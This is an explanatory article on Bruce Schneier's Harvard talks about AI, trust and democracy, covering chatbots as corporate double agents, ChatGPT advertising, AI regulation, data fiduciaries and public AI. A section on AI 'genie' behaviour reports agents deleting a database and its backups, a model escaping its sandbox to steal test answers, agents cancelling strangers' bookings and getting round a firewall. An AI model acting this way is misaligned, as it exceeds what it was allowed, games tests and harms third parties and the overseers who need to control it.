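# Bruce Schneier's Harvard talks on AI, trust and democracy (2023–2025)

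## The talks and the record of what was said

Between 2023 and 2025, Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, gave a series of talks at Harvard about artificial intelligence, trust and democracy. He discussed who controls AI systems, whose interests they serve, and how this affects the way people govern themselves. The two best-documented talks are "AI and Trust", a lunchtime seminar in September 2023, and an October 2025 talk on *Rewiring Democracy*, the book he wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Three others are much less well documented, and for two of those only the announcement survives.

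### The speakers

Schneier started in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI appoints Bruce Schneier as visiting senior policy fellow* (2025), an interview from the start of a year at the University of Toronto, he called his career "an endless series of generalizations". He went from mathematics to computer security, then to the economics and psychology of security, then to privacy policy, and then to AI.

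The Harvard talks draw directly on two of Schneier's earlier books. *Liars and Outliers* (2012) is about how societies get strangers to behave well enough to cooperate. As Schneier summarised it in *AI and Trust*, four things lead people to behave this way: their morals, their concern for their reputations, the law, and security technology. Morals and reputation work informally, between people. Law and technology scale better, so they allow larger and more complex societies. The 2023 talk starts from this division.

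*A Hacker's Mind* (2023) applies the idea of hacking beyond computing. Schneier defines a hack as the exploitation of a loophole in any system of rules, including tax codes as well as software. Writing the book led him to democracy, which he thinks people have hacked "mostly for the worse", as he told the interviewer for *Bruce Schneier Wants to Recreate Democracy*, a piece from the Ash Center, the Kennedy School's centre for the study of democratic governance. In December 2022 he brought dozens of scholars, practitioners and writers, including science fiction authors, to the Kennedy School and asked them to imagine governing themselves on a newly reached planet. His starting point was that the constitutional republic is the best government that mid-18th-century technology could produce. Travel was hard, so each community sent one person to a distant capital to make laws for everyone else.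 If technology shaped those institutions that much, a new technology might reshape them. *Rewiring Democracy* grew out of this thinking.

Schneier has been an adjunct lecturer in public policy at Harvard, teaching, in his words, "cryptography to students who deliberately did not take math as undergraduates". He is also a fellow of the university's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and a non-resident senior fellow of the Ash Center.

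Nathan Sanders is a data scientist whose research spans machine learning, astrophysics and public health. While a fellow at Berkman Klein, he co-founded MAPLE, a platform that helps Massachusetts residents testify to their state legislature, according to the biography that the research institute Data & Society (2025) published for an event with him and Schneier.

### Five talks and what survives of them

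Three of the five talks were part of the AI Cyber Lunch, a seminar series at the Belfer Center, the Kennedy School's centre for science and international affairs. Schneier had organised the series since autumn 2022 with Cathy O'Neil, who works on the fairness of algorithms, according to the Belfer Center's *Series Explores AI and Algorithm Regulations and Practices* (2022).

| Date | Host | Title | What survives |
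|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2023 | Belfer Center (AI Cyber Lunch) | "How AI Breaks Trust", later "AI and Trust" | Full text by Schneier; no recording |
| Unknown | Belfer Center (AI Cyber Lunch) | "Reimagining Democracy for the Age of AI" | Announcement only |
| 3 October 2024 | Belfer Center (AI Cyber Lunch) | "AI and Power" | Announcement only |
| 25 November 2024 | AI World Society conference, an outside event at Harvard's Loeb House | Talk on AI for politics and democracy | Video; no text |
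| 22 October 2025 | Ash Center, with Berkman Klein as co-sponsor | "Rewiring Democracy" book talk | Video; no transcript |

The September 2023 talk is the only one with a full text. The Belfer Center advertised it in its *AI Cyber Lunch* notice as "How AI Breaks Trust" and said that it would not be recorded. The organisers also barred attendees, including journalists, from recording it themselves without written permission. On 27 November the centre published Schneier's text under the title "AI and Trust". It reads like a speaking script, in which he refers to the people "in this room" and at one point admits that he has just made the mistake he is describing. But it is not a transcript, so he may have revised it in the two months after the talk, and it omits the audience's questions. The text also makes stronger claims than the advertisement. The centre had called the outcome for trust "still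 unclear", whereas Schneier predicts that companies will exploit their users' trust and concludes that only government can stop them.

The only record of "Reimagining Democracy for the Age of AI" is the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch* notice, which again ruled out recording. The centre said Schneier would go "far beyond deepfakes", the faked videos that dominated discussion of AI and elections, and would cover AI legislators, AI judges, laws written by AI and law enforcement by AI. The notice is undated. *International PolCampaigns Expo 2024* lists Schneier's engagements from January to May 2024 and includes no Harvard lunch, though he may have left in-house seminars off the list. Schneier published an essay on a similar subject, "Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy", in November 2023, and the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* collection includes it. The University of Montana's *Reimagining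 Democracy in the Age of AI*, which has almost the same title as the talk, describes a public dialogue in Bozeman in July 2024. A date in the academic year 2023–24 would fit, but that is a guess.

Schneier's essay *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024) is probably the closest published text to this lost talk. Its section on "AI-assisted legislators" covers software that summarises constituents' letters and drafts bills, and the essay's divisions resemble those of the later book.

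"AI and Power" was scheduled for Thursday 3 October 2024, from noon to one o'clock, at the Kennedy School, according to the Benton Institute's *AI and Power* (2024) calendar entry. In the Belfer Center's *AI and Power* notice, the organisers again forbade recording. They described AI as a "power-enhancing technology" and compared it to having employees, assistants or minions, competent or not, who let whoever controls them do more. Schneier was to discuss the companies that create AI systems, the people and industries best able to use them, and the countries where they are developed. His conclusions about these are unknown. The nearest substitute is a written interview from a year later, Jacobsen (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, which opens with a question about how policy could spread AI's power more widely. Sanders also took part, so the interview is weak evidence of what Schneier alone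 said in 2024.

The Loeb House talk took place at Harvard but was not a Harvard event. The Michael Dukakis Institute's notice, *Bruce Schneier Talks at “AIWS* (2024), links to a video and describes the talk in two sentences, which give little more than its subject, AI's implications for democratic governance. *Talks* (Schneier, 2024), his own archive of that year's recordings, omits it but includes an August 2024 talk at TEDxBillings, in Montana, on how AI will affect politics, legislation, bureaucracy, the legal system and citizens. That recording is another useful guide to his thinking on institutions at the time.

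The book talk is the best documented of the talks after "AI and Trust". According to Harvard Kennedy School's *In-Person Book Talk* (2025), it ran from noon to one o'clock on 22 October 2025, with remarks from both authors followed by questions. The moderator was Danielle Allen, who directs the Ash Center's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. In January 2024, she and Glen Weyl had warned in print that generative AI could undermine democracy through deception on a new scale and through concentrations of power not accountable to any electorate. The Ash Center's *In-Person Book Talk* notice limited seats to Harvard ID holders but offered everyone else a livestream, and the video is still available through Schneier's *Book Talk—Rewiring Democracy* page. A month later, in *More on Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier (2025) singled out this event among all his book events as "particularly good".

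Neither the Ash Center nor Schneier has published a transcript of the video. The written sources for the authors' views are therefore the book and other interviews, such as a podcast that WPSU (2026), a Pennsylvania public radio station, published with a transcript in February 2026, or Schneier's conversation with the Canada School of Public Service during his Toronto year. These are good evidence of what the two men think, but it would be inaccurate to quote them as words from the Harvard talk.

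In *Upcoming Speaking Engagements*, Schneier (2025) listed two other events that could be confused with the book talk: an appearance at the Cambridge Public Library the same evening, sponsored by the Harvard Bookstore, and an online talk for Data & Society the next day. The Berkman Klein Center seems to have co-sponsored the Ash Center event and held no *Rewiring Democracy* talk of its own. Its profile of Schneier lists two events for these years: an online conversation in May 2023 about balancing openness and security in generative AI research, and the launch of another scholar's book in March 2024. His last talk there on one of his own books was in 2018.

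Schneier also made smaller appearances at Harvard. The Harvard STS Program, the Kennedy School's programme on science, technology and society, had him on a panel about AI and democracy in April 2024. An undated AI Cyber Lunch talk, "The Coming AI Hackers", was based on a 2021 essay. In its *AI Cyber Lunch* notice for the talk, the Belfer Center recasts the question from *A Hacker's Mind* as what happens when AI systems themselves learn to hack economic and political systems.

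### From trust to institutions

In September 2023, Schneier spoke about trust, warning that people would mistake AI services for friends and that the companies behind them would profit from the mistake. A year later he spoke about power and who gains more of it from AI. By October 2025 he and Sanders were going through the institutions of democracy one at a time. His emphasis had changed more than his views. He had already given a keynote on rethinking democracy for the age of AI in April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a large annual security meeting, and he returned there two years later to talk about trust. His summary in *Upcoming Speaking Events* divides trust into two parts, whether the company behind an AI will manipulate its users and whether an outsider has hacked the system. The three subjects are also connected. In the 2023 text he had already argued that people who think of an AI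 as a friend forget how powerful its owner is, and that they may have no choice but to rely on the AI. A court or legislature that comes to depend on a company's AI could end up in much the same position.

### The book

MIT Press published *Rewiring Democracy: How AI Will Transform Our Politics, Government, and Citizenship* on 21 October 2025, the day before the Ash Center talk. The book has 43 short chapters in seven parts. The introductory part includes a chapter on democracy as an information system, which turns individual preferences into group decisions and carries them out. The next five parts cover politics, legislators, administration, courts and citizens, and the last covers making AI benefit democracy.

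Each of the five middle parts opens with one or two "background" chapters on a general property of AI, such as its mistakes or biases. In Schneier's *Table of Contents*, the subjects of the earlier talks appear in the part on citizens, whose two background chapters are "AI and Power" and "Trustworthy AI." That part closes with the most speculative idea in the list, a personal political proxy: an AI that infers a citizen's views and expresses them, or even votes, on the citizen's behalf.

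Schneier (2025), in *My Latest Book*, wrote that some of the book describes things already happening but "much of what we write about is speculation". He and Sanders chose to be optimistic about what AI will be able to do, partly because starting a discussion of its social effects requires some optimism. They also focused on functioning democracies, which was awkward because they were writing during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the first months of the second Trump administration. They end by calling for public AI, systems that a government, university or non-profit builds for general use. Seven chapters, including those on lawyers, political proxies and how to build AI for democracy, are free to read through the book page of Schneier and Sanders (2025), *Rewiring Democracy*.

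### Four terms from AI

Schneier spoke to policy audiences and explained little of the technology, but his arguments depend on a few facts about how it works.

A *language model* is a program that calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. To produce an answer, the program selects a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training on example answers and people's ratings of its replies turns the model into a chatbot that responds to requests. Any slant the model acquires in training is spread across those billions of numbers, so users can't identify it by looking at them.

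A chatbot's *hidden instructions*, or system prompt, are ordinary text that the company running the service writes and its software places ahead of the user's first message. The model processes the instructions and the question together, so an instruction to avoid some topic, or to mention the company's own products first, can shape every answer without appearing on the user's screen. The company can change the instructions in minutes without retraining the model. Some companies publish these prompts. In the 2023 talk, Schneier listed "their secret instructions" among the things users would not know about their AI services, along with the training and the biases.

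An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and this repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. A slanted instruction that would slant a chatbot's answer can lead an agent to make a purchase or file a form. In 2023 Schneier described the personal digital assistant as one of the technology's promises. By October 2025 he was also writing about attackers who used AI agents to automate parts of their hacking.

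An *open-weight model* is a model whose parameters anyone can download and run, given suitable hardware. People who run a model themselves write its instructions, so no company can add a hidden prompt. But biases from training remain, and the developer may keep the training data secret. An open-weight model is not necessarily public AI, partly because many come from companies, and publishing the weights does not make the developer answerable to the public.

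## Why people trust AI services that work for someone else

Schneier opened the 2023 talk by listing the people he had trusted before 10:30 that morning, including an Uber driver, a flight crew, the airline's maintenance engineers, whoever made his breakfast and thousands of other motorists. Nearly all were strangers and any of them could have hurt him, yet he had hardly thought about it. The rest of his argument depends on why this trust was reasonable.

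### Two kinds of trust

Schneier sorted the four sources of good behaviour from *Liars and Outliers* into two pairs. Morals and concern for reputation support *interpersonal trust*, relying on a person because one knows their character and intentions. Laws and security technology support *social trust*, relying on strangers and organisations because rules and devices make their behaviour predictable. Social trust doesn't require knowing what anyone intends, so passengers on a train can be fairly confident that a stranger won't steal a bag, even though he may want to.

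Schneier's main example is sending a parcel across town. You can ask a friend to take it or pay the Post Office, and either way it will probably arrive. But the Post Office carries parcels for anyone who pays, not just for friends, so a delivery service can grow to cover the world. Lending changed in the same way. Borrowers once needed a personal relationship with a banker, but now lenders use algorithms to decide, and borrowers have more lenders to choose from. Schneier acknowledged that a system dealing with millions of people has to follow rules and ignore most of each person's circumstances, and that any prejudice in the rules affects everyone.

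Schneier treated reputation as a basis for interpersonal trust, but it can also work at scale if somebody keeps the records. He used Uber as an example of technology making strangers safe, partly because drivers and passengers rate each other. Those ratings are reputations that a company's software collects and acts on. He also said that corporations are "precisely as immoral" as the law and their reputations allow, which implies that reputation restrains companies as well as individuals.

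Schneier worries that people expect more goodwill than there is, and they can make that mistake even if trust is a spectrum rather than two separate kinds, as a critic could argue. A patient may trust a family doctor both because they have known each other for twenty years and because the doctor is licensed. This overlap weakens the neat pairing of each source of trust with one kind. But the patient can still be wrong about whether the doctor takes money from a drug company, and overestimating the doctor's goodwill can be harmful even if the error is one of degree.

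The philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance describes the mistake better: people trust something that they should only rely on. Someone who relies on an alarm clock doesn't think it cares whether they wake up. If it fails they are annoyed, whereas a friend who deliberately let them oversleep would have betrayed them. Schneier described social trust as "no more than reliability and predictability", which is close to reliance. But his term fits a bank better, because "reliance" understates what customers are owed by an institution whose people, unlike a clock, can make and break promises.

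### How a service comes to look like a friend

Schneier calls it a category error to treat an organisation's service as a friend, and he thinks people made the same mistake with companies long before AI. English uses the same grammar for people and corporations, and the law gives corporations some of the same rights as people. Companies encourage the confusion with mascots, spokesmodels and chatty social media accounts, because customers who feel friendly towards a brand are more profitable.

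People use search engines and shopping sites as if these services worked for them. Schneier called them double agents because they appear to act for their users while also acting for their owners, against the users' interests. His examples were Google results that lead with paid links, social media feeds full of sponsored posts and Amazon searches that return products whose sellers paid for their position. He also described data brokers, which buy records of what people do online, assemble them into dossiers and sell these to firms that want to influence the same people.

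Schneier expected AI to make this worse for two reasons. First, people are used to treating anything that speaks their language as a person, even cartoon characters. Second, a personal assistant is more useful the more it knows, so users will want it to know about their email, calendar, moods and worries, and some will use it as a therapist.

Both reasons assume that things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. This is mostly true of human beings. People don't mistake a tax office for a person, because it looks like the bureaucracy it is. A chatbot is a system that seems like a person, and Schneier thought the gap between its surface and its inside was wider than in anything people had met before.

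He also thought companies had chosen to make AI services seem like companions, when they could have made them look more like search engines. He repeated the point in Schneier (2026), *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, where he blamed companies' pursuit of profit and market share for chatbots that flatter their users and present themselves as people. The claim about flattery is easy to believe, because a model trained on people's ratings of its replies will drift towards pleasing them if they rate pleasing replies higher. The motive is harder to establish, since a company with no wish to deceive anyone might choose ordinary conversation because it is an easy way to use a computer.

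Clearing up the confusion wouldn't solve everything, because people sometimes lack the power to choose whom they rely on. Schneier said that people trust the local police partly because there are no other police to call. He then corrected himself, saying that they "entrust" themselves to the police because they have no choice. Similarly, a job applicant may understand that an AI screening system belongs to the employer and still have to go through it.

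Schneier called the double-agent problem "hidden exploitation" and listed other ways in which trust in AI can fail:

- fraud, in which the AI is actually trying to steal from the user
- mistaken expertise, when a confident tone makes the AI seem more knowledgeable than it is
- incompetence, when the user believes it can do something it can't
- inconsistency, when the user expects it to repeat a behaviour and it doesn't
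- illegality, when the user wrongly assumes that it will obey the law

Only hidden exploitation and fraud need somebody with bad intentions. An honest company could sell a product with all the other faults.

### One hotel recommendation

Schneier asked his audience how they would know whether a chatbot had recommended a hotel because it was the best choice or because the hotel had paid the AI company.

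Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel in Santa Fe for under $200 a night, and four hotels qualify. The owner of one of them, the Alameda, pays the AI company for each booking. The company adds a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions telling the model to prefer the Alameda whenever it fits the request. The traveller then reads a friendly, accurate paragraph saying that the Alameda is on a side street, has good reviews and costs $180.

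The company knows about the payment, the instruction and the three other hotels, and it may know from earlier conversations that this traveller rarely compares prices. The traveller knows none of this and, most importantly, can't see the answer the chatbot would have given without the payment. Asking the chatbot whether anyone paid for the recommendation helps little, because the company also writes the instructions for answering that question. A rival chatbot might suggest another hotel, but that wouldn't show that the first recommendation was paid for, since two honest advisers could also disagree.

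Detecting the instruction's effect requires comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the model puts the Alameda first in 40% of its answers without the instruction and in 60% with it, no single answer would reveal the difference, but someone able to run both versions would usually find it with about a hundred answers from each. Only the company can switch the instruction off, so outsiders can't run this test unless the company lets them or a law requires it to.

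### What the companies did about advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a mock-up close to this example. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) shows a conversation about a trip to Santa Fe with a sponsored listing for desert cottages. Unlike the Alameda's owner, the advertiser gets a labelled space separate from the answer. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, a rule it called "answer independence".

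The ads started in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Users can turn personalisation off. Advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks, not conversations. OpenAI excluded users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

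By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though not all of them see ads.

OpenAI also said that its ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses these to find ads that might match, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model trained to select ads interprets the conversation and proposes candidates. It and the rest of the ad system run separately from the model that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising can't delay an answer.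 Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the ad model infers what the user wants from several messages and that auctions help decide which ad appears.

If the company's own description is accurate, this design is much better for users than the Alameda arrangement. But neither of its two statements of the advertising rules mentions an outside auditor who could confirm it. In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its "consumer trust metrics". That is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because users would also go on trusting ChatGPT if the answers were slanted and nobody had noticed.

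In September OpenAI moved closer to the kind of selling Schneier had imagined. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. According to a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, the test was limited to some American advertisers, and OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. Users can see from the label who is paying, but they can still warm to a sales agent that talks just like the assistant they were just using. The part of the 2023 argument about conversation concerned this effect.

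How accurate Schneier's prediction was depends on what he meant by a double agent. He said that double agents work "secretly" for their owners, but his examples included sponsored posts, which are labeled. If openly paid placement counts, along with the use of private conversations to choose it, the largest chatbot fitted his description within two and a half years. If the payment has to change the answer without the user's knowledge, OpenAI's documents contain no evidence that this happened. A company could do it with one line of text, which is reason enough to want a check but doesn't show that any company has done it.

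Schneier asked whether a chatbot would slant its explanation of a political issue towards its owner's position, or towards the party that had paid the most. Keeping ads out of political conversations doesn't settle this, because the chatbot's answer could still be slanted. Researchers can instruct a chatbot to argue for one side and measure how far people's opinions move, or plant paid recommendations and count how many users notice. These experiments measure how a slanted system could affect people, but finding out whether a company has slanted its own system requires access to it.

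### Paying customers and competitors

Schneier said that the market would not produce trustworthy AI on its own. One objection is that people can pay for a service that works for them or switch to a competitor.

Some evidence supports this reply. OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions carry no ads, and users of the free tier can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Its competitor Anthropic went further in February 2026, days before ads appeared in ChatGPT. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising because it wanted Claude to act "unambiguously" in users' interests. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*, the pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements that users did not request. Anthropic said its own analysis had found that many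 conversations were sensitive or deeply personal. Anthropic is competing for customers by promising not to be a double agent, which Schneier's account of corporate incentives gives little reason to expect.

Whether customers pay is a poor guide to whom a service works for, however. ChatGPT Go subscribers see ads even though the plan cost $8 a month in the United States when OpenAI announced them. Competition also works best on things customers can observe. Customers would notice if Claude showed sponsored links, and Anthropic's reputation would suffer. But nobody outside the company can check whether a payment has moved one hotel above another, so customers have to take that part of the pledge on trust, just as ChatGPT users have to trust OpenAI's pledge of answer independence. Subscriptions can also create a conflict of interest, because a company that wants people to renew has a reason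 to flatter them.

### When nobody told the AI to cheat

The dangers described so far come from AI that does what its owner wants. AI can also fail to do what its owner wants, but in 2023 Schneier had little patience with the best-known version of this fear.

In May of that year, Schneier signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI among the dangers "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he had described fear of AI as more a mirror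 of society than a sign of what was coming.

In the September talk, Schneier brought up the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is making paperclips and which destroys the earth to do it. He called this "a weird fear". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had pointed out that corporations pursue one goal whatever the harm, and Charlie Stross, also a science fiction writer, calls them "slow AI". Schneier concluded from them that fear of AI is mostly fear of capitalism. Later in the talk he said that AIs "don't have agency" and that a human is always responsible for what they do, at least in the near future.

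The comparison with corporations doesn't remove the fear. If companies chase profit further than anyone would have chosen, they are an example of a system that does harm by pursuing its target too well. Schneier's remark about agency also conflates legal responsibility with control. One can think a company should be legally responsible for its AI without believing that it can predict or control what the AI does, but his idea of AI as a double agent assumes that the owner has a good deal of control.

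Schneier's 2021 conference talk *The Coming AI Hackers*, like the Harvard lunch of the same name, had already dealt with AIs hacking social and economic systems. On 7 August 2026 he gave a keynote on the subject at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and adapted it as an essay, Schneier (2026), *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*. He distinguished people who attack AI systems, people who use AI to attack other systems, and AIs that hack systems on their own without malice. He called the last of these "the weirdest and potentially the most destabilizing", and thought it worse than an AI finding loopholes on someone's orders because people might never learn that it had happened.

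Schneier's explanation is that people never state their goals completely. Someone sent out for coffee knows without being told not to buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger, but a program has only the goal it was given. One researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier's more serious example was Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly cheated by programming cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. An AI asked to design an engine that performs well and passes the test might find the same trick without recognizing it as cheating, and its programmers might be pleased with the results.

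Schneier calls this the genie problem, after stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded. By September he had real cases, which he and Raghavan describe in *AIs as Modern Genies*. One AI agent ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database along with the backups. An unreleased OpenAI model, given a hacking test, escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Schneier and Raghavan propose the genie coefficient, a measure of how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) relays a similar finding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one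 challenge.

Part of Schneier's view stayed the same. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) complained that headlines about AI "going rogue" excuse the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies. In one of his examples, from Australia, OpenAI's agents were looking for a health statistic when they ran into a firewall. They probed the site for weaknesses and then fetched the file from a server meant for testing. Schneier stressed that the file was public and that not every episode of this kind is a cyberattack. That's fair, but at DEF CON he had defined a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted, and the agents' way around the firewall seems to fit that definition.

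He also wrote in that post that human hackers equipped with AI worried him much more than AI acting by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the keynote seven weeks earlier. Perhaps he meant that human attackers are the bigger problem now and that AI finding loopholes by itself will be more disruptive later, but he didn't say so. His opinion of how much an AI can do that nobody asked for had clearly changed since 2023. He no longer treated this as a distraction from the behaviour of companies, though he hadn't concluded that machines have wishes of their own.

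An AI agent can undermine social trust, which for Schneier consists of predictability, even when nobody has paid to influence it. If the traveller's hotel in Santa Fe were full, for example, an agent might get the room by cancelling another guest's booking. Its hidden instructions could be innocent, and it would have served its user too faithfully. An auditor looking for secret payments would find nothing wrong, even though nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

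## Company duties and publicly built AI

Schneier thought only government could make AI services trustworthy, just as its safety codes let people board planes and eat in restaurants without worrying. In the 2023 talk, he asked for laws on transparency and safety, with penalties large enough to change how companies behave. He also wanted a duty of loyalty for organisations that hold personal data, and AI models that the public builds for itself.

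### Rules for the people behind the AI

Transparency laws would make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. This would help with hidden exploitation and mistaken expertise, since users who know where a model tends to go wrong have less reason to trust its confident tone. A regulator would have to check what the companies disclosed. Even accurate disclosures can be useless, however. For example, the traveller in Santa Fe would learn nothing about the Alameda from a sentence in the terms of service about payments from travel partners.

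The safety laws Schneier described would determine when an AI may affect the world. They address incompetence and matter most for agents. Legislators would have to write the limits in advance, and they would face the genie problem, because few people drafting rules for a booking agent would think to forbid it from cancelling a stranger's reservation. Holding the company responsible for whatever its agent does avoids the need for a complete list, which is a good argument for Schneier's insistence on regulating people and companies.

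Schneier proposes penalties for fraud and illegality, but they work only if somebody notices the offence. Suppose a company can make $50 million from slanted recommendations and regulators have a one-in-ten chance of catching it. A fine below $500 million would leave the scheme profitable on average.

Schneier said that countries writing AI laws, with the EU furthest along, were making a "critical mistake" by regulating the AIs and not the humans behind them. The charge was mistaken when he made it, because the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act already put duties on providers and users of AI systems. The Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on *providers*, who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and on *deployers*, who use one in their work. If the system screens job applicants, for example, the provider must manage its risks, document it and design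 it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep logs and tell applicants about it. Companies that make general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the largest models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these rules and 7% for banned practices.

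He could have made a stronger complaint about what triggers the duties. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, and it doesn't require companies to put their users' interests first. Recommending a hotel is a low-risk use, so the main duty is to tell the traveller that the adviser is a machine. The Act does ban manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a $180 room probably wouldn't count. Older consumer law is more useful. EU rules already require online search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, and American law prohibits deceptive business practices. The Alameda's secret payment may well be illegal under both, but nobody can enforce those laws while the instruction stays hidden.

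The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were also due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027.

The American state laws regulate companies directly, as Schneier wanted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The state has already opened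 registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law has much to do with double agents. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot could take money from hotels for years without causing harm on that scale. The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about what ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in every nine hours by August.

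### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn things about their clients that they could exploit, so the law makes them fiduciaries, people who must act in the client's interest. Schneier wanted companies that hold personal data to have a similar duty, as "data fiduciaries", and thought AI assistants made the idea more urgent.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, made the best-known case for giving online companies special duties to their users in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people depend on these companies, can't see what the companies do with their data, and hand it over partly because the companies invite their trust. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers owe special duties for the same reasons. American companies can argue that limits on their use of data violate their freedom of speech, but the law has long stopped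 lawyers from revealing or exploiting their clients' secrets, and Balkin thought it could treat online companies in a similar way. The duties he proposed were lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from data and advertising, but it couldn't win people's trust and then use their data against them.

Under the traditional rules for trustees, a fiduciary who takes a secret payment generally has to give it up even if the client lost nothing. If a data fiduciary law copied that rule, the traveller in the hotel case would no longer need to prove that another hotel was better.

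Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if shareholders profit from surveillance and targeted advertising, directors can't also be loyal to the people under surveillance. They also feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look respectable and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting how they make money.

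Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duty to shareholders has never allowed them to break the law. Directors who obey a pollution law don't breach that duty even if profits fall, and the same would be true of a law protecting users. He also saw no need to choose between fiduciary duties and competition law.

Balkin seems to be right about the legal conflict. But managers would still have an incentive to read the duty narrowly, and users still couldn't tell when they had done so. A duty of loyalty to users is also the wrong remedy when an agent cancels another guest's booking to help its user. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, which would create a similar duty, has been before Congress since 2018 but has not passed.

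### What makes a model public

The last remedy in the 2023 talk was a *public model*, which Schneier defined as "built by the public for the public". Universities, non-profits or governments would build it, and individuals could own and run copies. It had to be open, responsive to public demands, and accountable to political institutions as well as to the market. Anyone could build products on it, so he expected it to support a free market in AI and counterbalance corporate AI.

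Schneier distinguished publicly built AI from a corporate model that the public can use for free, a corporate model that a government has licensed, and an open-source model that anyone can examine and modify. He didn't describe these alternatives in detail, so their entries in the table are based on how such arrangements usually work.

| Model | Builder | Owner | Accountability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
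| Public model | Government, university or non-profit | Public body or non-profit; individuals can own copies | Political institutions and the public | Everyone, including people who want to build on it |
| Free corporate model | Company | Company | Shareholders and customers | Anyone, until the company changes its terms |
| Corporate model licensed by government | Company | Company | Shareholders, and the government as a customer | Officials and anyone they admit |
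| Open-source model | Anyone, often a company | Developer, with copies in users' hands | Often only the market | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The definition allows non-profit builders but requires political accountability, which most non-profits lack. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, but Sanders and Schneier (2026) noted in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the institute is not under public control and gets its computing from Google and NVIDIA.

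### Apertus

Their main example of public AI is Apertus, which the Swiss federal technology institutes EPFL and ETH Zurich built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released on 2 September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, describes two sizes of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

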